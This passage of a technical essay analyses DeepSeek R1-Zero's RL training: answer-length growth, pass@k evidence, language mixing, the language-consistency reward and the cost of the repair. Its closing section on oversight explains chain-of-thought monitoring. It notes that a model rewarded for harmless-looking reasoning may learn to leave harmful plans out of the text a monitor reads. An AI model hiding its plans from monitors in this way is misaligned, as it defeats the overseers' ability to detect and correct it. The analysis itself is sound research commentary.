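Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes this division by length and the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both versions. Answers grew longer under both while rewards rose, but after rewards leveled off, they kept growing only under standard GRPO. On the tests, Dr. GRPO also produced much shorter wrong answers, and its accuracy was similar. The division by length thus explains some of the later growth in that experiment, but not the growth that came with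 better results. Zeng and colleagues had also removed the division by length, and answers still grew in nine of their ten models.

It is unclear whether the criticism applies to R1-Zero. The objective DeepSeek published for R1-Zero does not divide by length, but a published formula doesn't reliably show what the code does. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm, and all five divide by length although PPO's formula does not. DeepSeek has released code for running R1-Zero but not the code that trained it.

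If the division had driven the growth, wrong answers should have lengthened much more than correct ones. But wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as correct ones in the base model and 1.65 times as long in R1-Zero. This indirect evidence is not conclusive, because the mix of problems in each group changed during training and the averages omit the longest answers. Still, a bias that favors short correct answers does not easily explain why correct answers grew eightfold.

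DeepSeek also suggests that training with PPO instead of GRPO may stop answers from growing. PPO usually subtracts a small penalty from the reward at every token for departing from the reference model, and these penalties add up. If the average penalty were 0.0001 per token, a 1,000-token answer would lose 0.1 and a 10,000-token answer would lose 1, the entire reward for being correct. GRPO keeps the penalty out of the reward. DeepSeek reports no experiment on this effect, but if the suggestion is right, R1-Zero's answers grew partly because DeepSeek chose GRPO.

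### New abilities or more reliable ones?

If the base model could already reflect and sometimes solve hard problems, RL may only have made its best behavior more reliable. DeepSeek gives a similar account, in which the base model could produce plausible candidate solutions because it had been trained on so much reasoning, and RL then picked out and strengthened the good ones.

Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If RL only makes existing successes more frequent, it should raise pass@1 but make little difference when k is large, because the base model will also succeed given enough attempts. DeepSeekMath found no improvement in pass@k, which led some researchers to think that RL only changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce.

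Zeng and colleagues found otherwise for Mistral-Small-24B. On two mathematics competitions, the trained model beat the base model by 13 to 30 percentage points at every k they tried, up to 128. They conclude that RL improved the model's fundamental reasoning abilities.

The data don't fully support that claim. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has only a 12% chance of solving it within 128, so the base model can have an ability that rarely shows up in this test. Base models also often fail to follow instructions or to stop writing, and some of the gap may come from fixing those failures. The result does rule out the simplest version of the reordering view, in which RL only raises the probability of answers that the base model would give within about a hundred tries.

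Other experiments show that the results of RL depend heavily on what the model learned beforehand. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of Llama-3.2-3B with Dr. GRPO. The original improved from 3.3% to 6.8% on average across five tests. A version with extra training on mathematical text improved from 6.0% to 14.8%. A third, also trained on mathematics questions joined to their answers, improved from 0.1% to 20.7%, so its starting score did not indicate how much RL could improve it. In another experiment, RL on grade-school problems nearly doubled a Qwen model's accuracy on much harder tests. Such easy problems can hardly have taught it advanced mathematics, so RL must have helped it use what it had already learned.

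RL can also leave a model performing well below what it could achieve. DeepSeek applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, and the model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead fine-tuned the same base model on answers from R1, it reached 72.6%. A model of this size can evidently learn to solve more of these problems than it did through RL on its own attempts.

DeepSeek reports how often the base model solved AIME questions on a single attempt, but not how many it could solve in 64 or 1,000 attempts. Those figures are needed for the deciding comparison with R1-Zero. Both models' weights are public, so other researchers could measure this.

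## Language mixing and poor readability: causes, repair and cost

Readers often could not follow how R1-Zero solved a problem. Guo and colleagues acknowledge its "poor readability" and language mixing, noting that it "occasionally" combined English and Chinese in one chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* also mentions that the text R1-Zero wrote for the user after its reasoning gave only the final answer. A user who could not follow the reasoning therefore had no other explanation to read.

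### How often R1-Zero mixed languages

The Nature paper gives no rate for language mixing, and DeepSeek's charts of R1-Zero's development track accuracy, length and reflective words but not language. The best available figures come from outside. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave the MATH-500 problems to several models in English and in Chinese. They counted each switch between the two languages, ignoring formulas. On the English problems, neither R1-Zero nor R1 switched even once. On the Chinese ones, the models differed widely:

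| Model | Chinese problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Share of tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |

DeepSeek built R1 partly to fix the language mixing, but R1 mixed languages on more problems than R1-Zero did. The two models seem to have mixed in different ways. R1-Zero switched languages about twice in each affected answer, and R1 switched about 16 times. Since R1 wrote less English overall, it was probably putting single English words into Chinese sentences, while R1-Zero switched rarely and stayed in the new language for a while. Long stretches in the wrong language are harder than single words for a reader who knows only one of the two languages.

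These rates may also be too low. Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. If R1-Zero gave a word in the other language a 0.01% chance at every token, greedy decoding would never pick it, but random sampling would pick at least one such word in 39% of 5,000-token answers. DeepSeek sampled randomly in both training and testing, and it warns that greedy decoding makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that their decoding method may explain why R1-Zero mixed less than R1.

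Nobody seems to have counted the other readability problems, but they probably included repetition, long paragraphs and blocks of code, which DeepSeek filtered out of later training data along with mixed languages.

### Weak scores on general tasks

R1-Zero also followed instructions poorly. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions about the form of its output. The base model scored 12 points higher, a rare case in which the training made the model clearly worse.

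| Test | Base model | R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 58.6 | 46.6 | 86.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate for open-ended answers) | – | 24.7 | 70.0 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | – | 12.2 | 49.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | – | 43.2 | 42.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20.1 | 30.3 | 24.9 |

DeepSeek-V3 is the same base model after ordinary SFT and RL, so the last column shows roughly what the usual recipe would have given.

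R1-Zero beat the base model on factual questions and matched DeepSeek-V3 at fixing real software, so it had kept its knowledge and its ability to program. Its worst results came on tests that depend heavily on presentation. For Aider-Polyglot, DeepSeek required edits in a "diff" format, a strict notation for changed lines, so a correct edit in the wrong notation fails. AlpacaEval's judge is another language model, and DeepSeek showed it only the final summary, without the reasoning. If R1-Zero's summaries were as bare on open-ended questions as they were in mathematics, the judge had little basis for preferring them. R1-Zero's AlpacaEval score of 24.7 may therefore reflect the summaries more than its understanding of the questions.

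### Why training did not prevent it

R1-Zero's rewards depended only on the answer and the tags, so training did not favor clear writing. If one correct answer to a question is entirely in English and another switches to Chinese halfway through, both receive the same reward and the same advantage. The update then makes every token in both answers more likely, including those that switch to Chinese. The penalty for diverging from the reference model was too weak to preserve the writing style.

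DeepSeek suggests that R1-Zero may mix languages because its base model was trained mostly on Chinese and English text. This explains which two languages it mixed, but not why it would switch between them in the middle of an argument, since most web pages use only one language.

The switching may be harmless drift that persists because nothing in the rewards discourages it. It may instead help the model reach correct answers, in which case the accuracy reward would reinforce it. Removing the switching should lower accuracy only in the second case.

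### Does mixing help a model reason?

If mixing helps, mixed-language answers should be correct more often than single-language answers to the same question. Li and colleagues tested this on saved versions of Tina, a small reasoning model trained with RL. Mixing increased during training, and the mixed answers did better. GRPO gives those answers higher advantages, so training makes mixing more common. This is good evidence that mixing is not just drift, at least in that model.

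Li and colleagues also made QwQ-32B-Preview reason only in Chinese on Chinese problems by blocking every English token. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 problems out of 500, which is too much to attribute to chance. They conclude that language mixing is a "deliberate strategy" for better reasoning.

That conclusion goes too far. Blocking tokens forces a model to choose different ones, which could lower accuracy even if the language made no difference, as Li and colleagues concede. On fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance examination, the model instead did better when it had to stay in Chinese. QwQ-32B-Preview also mixed languages on 77.4% of the Chinese problems but only 0.6% of the English ones, yet its accuracy was about the same in both languages, so reasoning in English alone worked about as well as reasoning in a mixture.

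A simpler explanation fits all of this: the model tends to switch to the language in which it usually reasons best. Switching to English helps with competition mathematics, where the model reasons best in English, but hurts on Chinese examination questions, which it probably handles better in Chinese. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) supports this explanation, finding that the mixing follows the models' internal language preferences. DeepSeek similarly reports that R1 may reason in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese.

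Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview often switched to an English word because it was shorter or more exact. For example, "undefined" is one token in English, while the Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms and stock phrases such as "wait a minute". When it was stuck, it sometimes changed language altogether, but often still failed to solve the problem.

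It may be possible to keep the useful language switches and drop the rest. Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity whether a given switch would help, and allowed, blocked or forced switches accordingly. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the examination questions, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 points across five random splits of the problems. On the examination questions, the network's score for choosing well was close to zero, so the gain there is hard to attribute to good choices. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) instead used fine-tuning to teach models the kinds of switching associated with better results. The density of the switches, their accuracy in meaning and the main language of the text all predicted performance. The fine-tuning increased the favorable kinds of switching most in languages with little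 training data, where a model has the most to gain from using a stronger language.

Not every experiment favors language mixing. Xie and colleagues found that mixing in a smaller model was associated with worse results on logic puzzles. Li and colleagues cite this finding but discount it because it came from a single dataset. That objection is fair, although Li and colleagues' own experiments cover only mathematics.

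None of these experiments intervened on R1-Zero, and its figures are a poor fit for the theory that RL causes mixing. R1-Zero is the only model in Li and colleagues' comparison that went straight from a base model to RL, so it should show the effect most cleanly. Yet it mixed languages on 10.9% of Chinese problems, against 32.2% for its base model. Li and colleagues reasonably set the base model's figure aside because that model tended to ramble, but without it there is no sound baseline for saying that RL made R1-Zero mix more. A direct test would sample many answers per question from R1-Zero and compare the mixed ones with the rest.

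### The repair: rewritten examples

*DeepSeek-R1* describes step by step how DeepSeek made the cold-start data, the readable examples on which it first fine-tuned R1:

1. DeepSeek collected thousands of varied reasoning questions and sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each.
2. Programs discarded solutions with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages.
3. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style.
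4. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more solutions in that style, using the human versions as a guide. DeepSeek told it to translate the reasoning into the language of the question and to write a proper summary without adding new steps.
5. People checked the results.

Rewriting R1-Zero's raw reasoning reversed the principle behind the model, because people decided what good reasoning should look like. DeepSeek did this even though it acknowledges that the raw reasoning may have had potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors".

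DeepSeek says it preferred examples in the first person for a commercial reason, because users find reasoning more engaging when it sounds like someone thinking aloud. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". A mathematics example from R1's later training data begins, "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem", and soon includes "Hmm, okay".

DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid reasoning style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It says the style mainly reflects patterns its engineers put there and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence. R1's use of "hmm" is therefore partly a result of those engineers' choices, whereas R1-Zero began using "wait" during RL without examples to imitate.

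### The repair: a reward for staying in one language

Fine-tuning on clean examples was not enough, because mixing returned during RL. DeepSeek therefore added a language consistency reward:

$$R_{language} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

If a chain of thought is supposed to be in English and 170 of its 200 words are, it scores 0.85. DeepSeek adds this score directly to the other rewards. A correct answer with that score gets 1.85 points for accuracy and language together, while a wrong answer entirely in English gets 1. A correct answer entirely in the wrong language would also get 1. The language reward therefore mainly affects how answers that are equally correct rank against each other.

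The language-consistency reward can have a surprisingly strong effect when a group's answers otherwise score the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 answers to a question are correct and properly tagged but one contains foreign words, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87, whether it has one foreign word or thirty.

Surprisingly, despite this pressure, R1 still mixed languages on 27.1% of the Chinese problems. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 may help explain why. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on 800,000 examples, after filtering out mixed-language reasoning, and used no RL. The two that Li and colleagues tested still switched languages on 21% and 24% of the Chinese problems. The filter may have missed stray English terms, or the mixing may have carried over from the models' original training. Guo and colleagues also report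 that mixing often appeared in R1's last RL stage, especially when the training questions came in several languages.

DeepSeek tested the language reward by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. This was one of the small models that had already learned to imitate R1, not R1-Zero itself. Without the reward, the model's language became less consistent as training went on. With the reward, consistency held steady, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly.

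Several later papers, including one by Li and colleagues, cite this drop as a sign that mixing helps reasoning. The evidence is weak because the drop was small, came from one small model, and did not appear in mathematics, where the case for mixing is supposed to be strongest. It may even come from how the reward counts words, which DeepSeek does not explain. Code is full of English keywords and names, so a model discussing a program in Chinese could lose points without really lapsing into English.

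In the token-blocking experiment, preventing QwQ-32B-Preview from generating English lowered its mathematics score by 5.6 points, whereas training a model to stay in one language caused almost no loss. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ, but it suggests that a model can be trained to reason well in one language, and that part of the 5.6-point loss came from the sudden restriction.

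### What the repair cost

DeepSeek published scores for three intermediate versions of R1, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Dev1 is the base model fine-tuned on the cold-start data. Dev2 adds RL with the language reward. For Dev3, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on the 800,000 examples, many of them solutions sampled from the model after the first round of RL. A final round of RL turned Dev3 into R1.

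| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

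Dev1 was trained from the base model, rather than from R1-Zero, by imitating a few thousand rewritten solutions before any RL of its own. This cold start raised the AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, a large gain, but Dev1 was still 18.9 points below R1-Zero's 77.9%. On the Chinese olympiad it was 30.1 points below. DeepSeek calls this a partial degradation and attributes it to the small number of examples, but the AIME gap mostly reflects how much of R1-Zero's training Dev1 had not yet had.

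The finished R1 provides better evidence of any lasting loss in performance. It scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME and was far better at programming and following instructions. But it remained 9.3 points behind on the Chinese olympiad and 4.3 points behind on GPQA Diamond, and DeepSeek marks both gaps as statistically significant.

Making R1 more readable may explain part of those gaps. The olympiad result is consistent with the idea that R1-Zero benefited from switching to English on Chinese questions, but GPQA Diamond is in English, where R1-Zero hardly mixed languages at all. Other differences in training may also have contributed. R1-Zero finished its training with the doubled length limit, while R1's first round of RL kept the original one. R1 also had to learn writing, conversation and harmlessness. DeepSeek did not train a version of R1 that differed only in readability, so nobody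 can say how much each change contributed to the gaps.

### Why readability matters for oversight

Readable reasoning is useful for safety monitoring as well as for the user. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a monitor checks the reasoning an AI system writes as it works for signs of trouble, which is only possible if the monitor can interpret the text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes this monitoring as one of several layers of defense, alongside safety training, behavioral tests and code review.

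Guo and colleagues say that R1-Zero's format reward enhances interpretability by separating the reasoning from the answer. It does help readers find the reasoning, but a page of repetitive algebra in mixed languages earns the same format reward as a clear proof. The language reward measures clarity only slightly better, since 200 English words of nonsense would get the full score of 1.

Skipped steps and private shorthand would probably be harder for a monitor to handle than language mixing, especially if the monitor is weak. Many monitors are language models, and one that reads both English and Chinese can follow a switch between them, much as DeepSeek-V3 could translate R1-Zero's reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* argues that strong models need to write reasoning that weaker ones can follow, partly because developers on a budget may rely on cheap monitors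 for safety.

Making reasoning look better can also make it less informative. In R1's final training, the helpfulness reward covered only the summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but the safety reward covered the reasoning as well. A model trained with that safety reward may learn not to plan anything harmful, or it may learn to leave such plans out of its written reasoning. A monitor reading the text could not tell which had happened. R1-Zero's reasoning was messier but not subject to this pressure, because DeepSeek never rewarded it for looking harmless.
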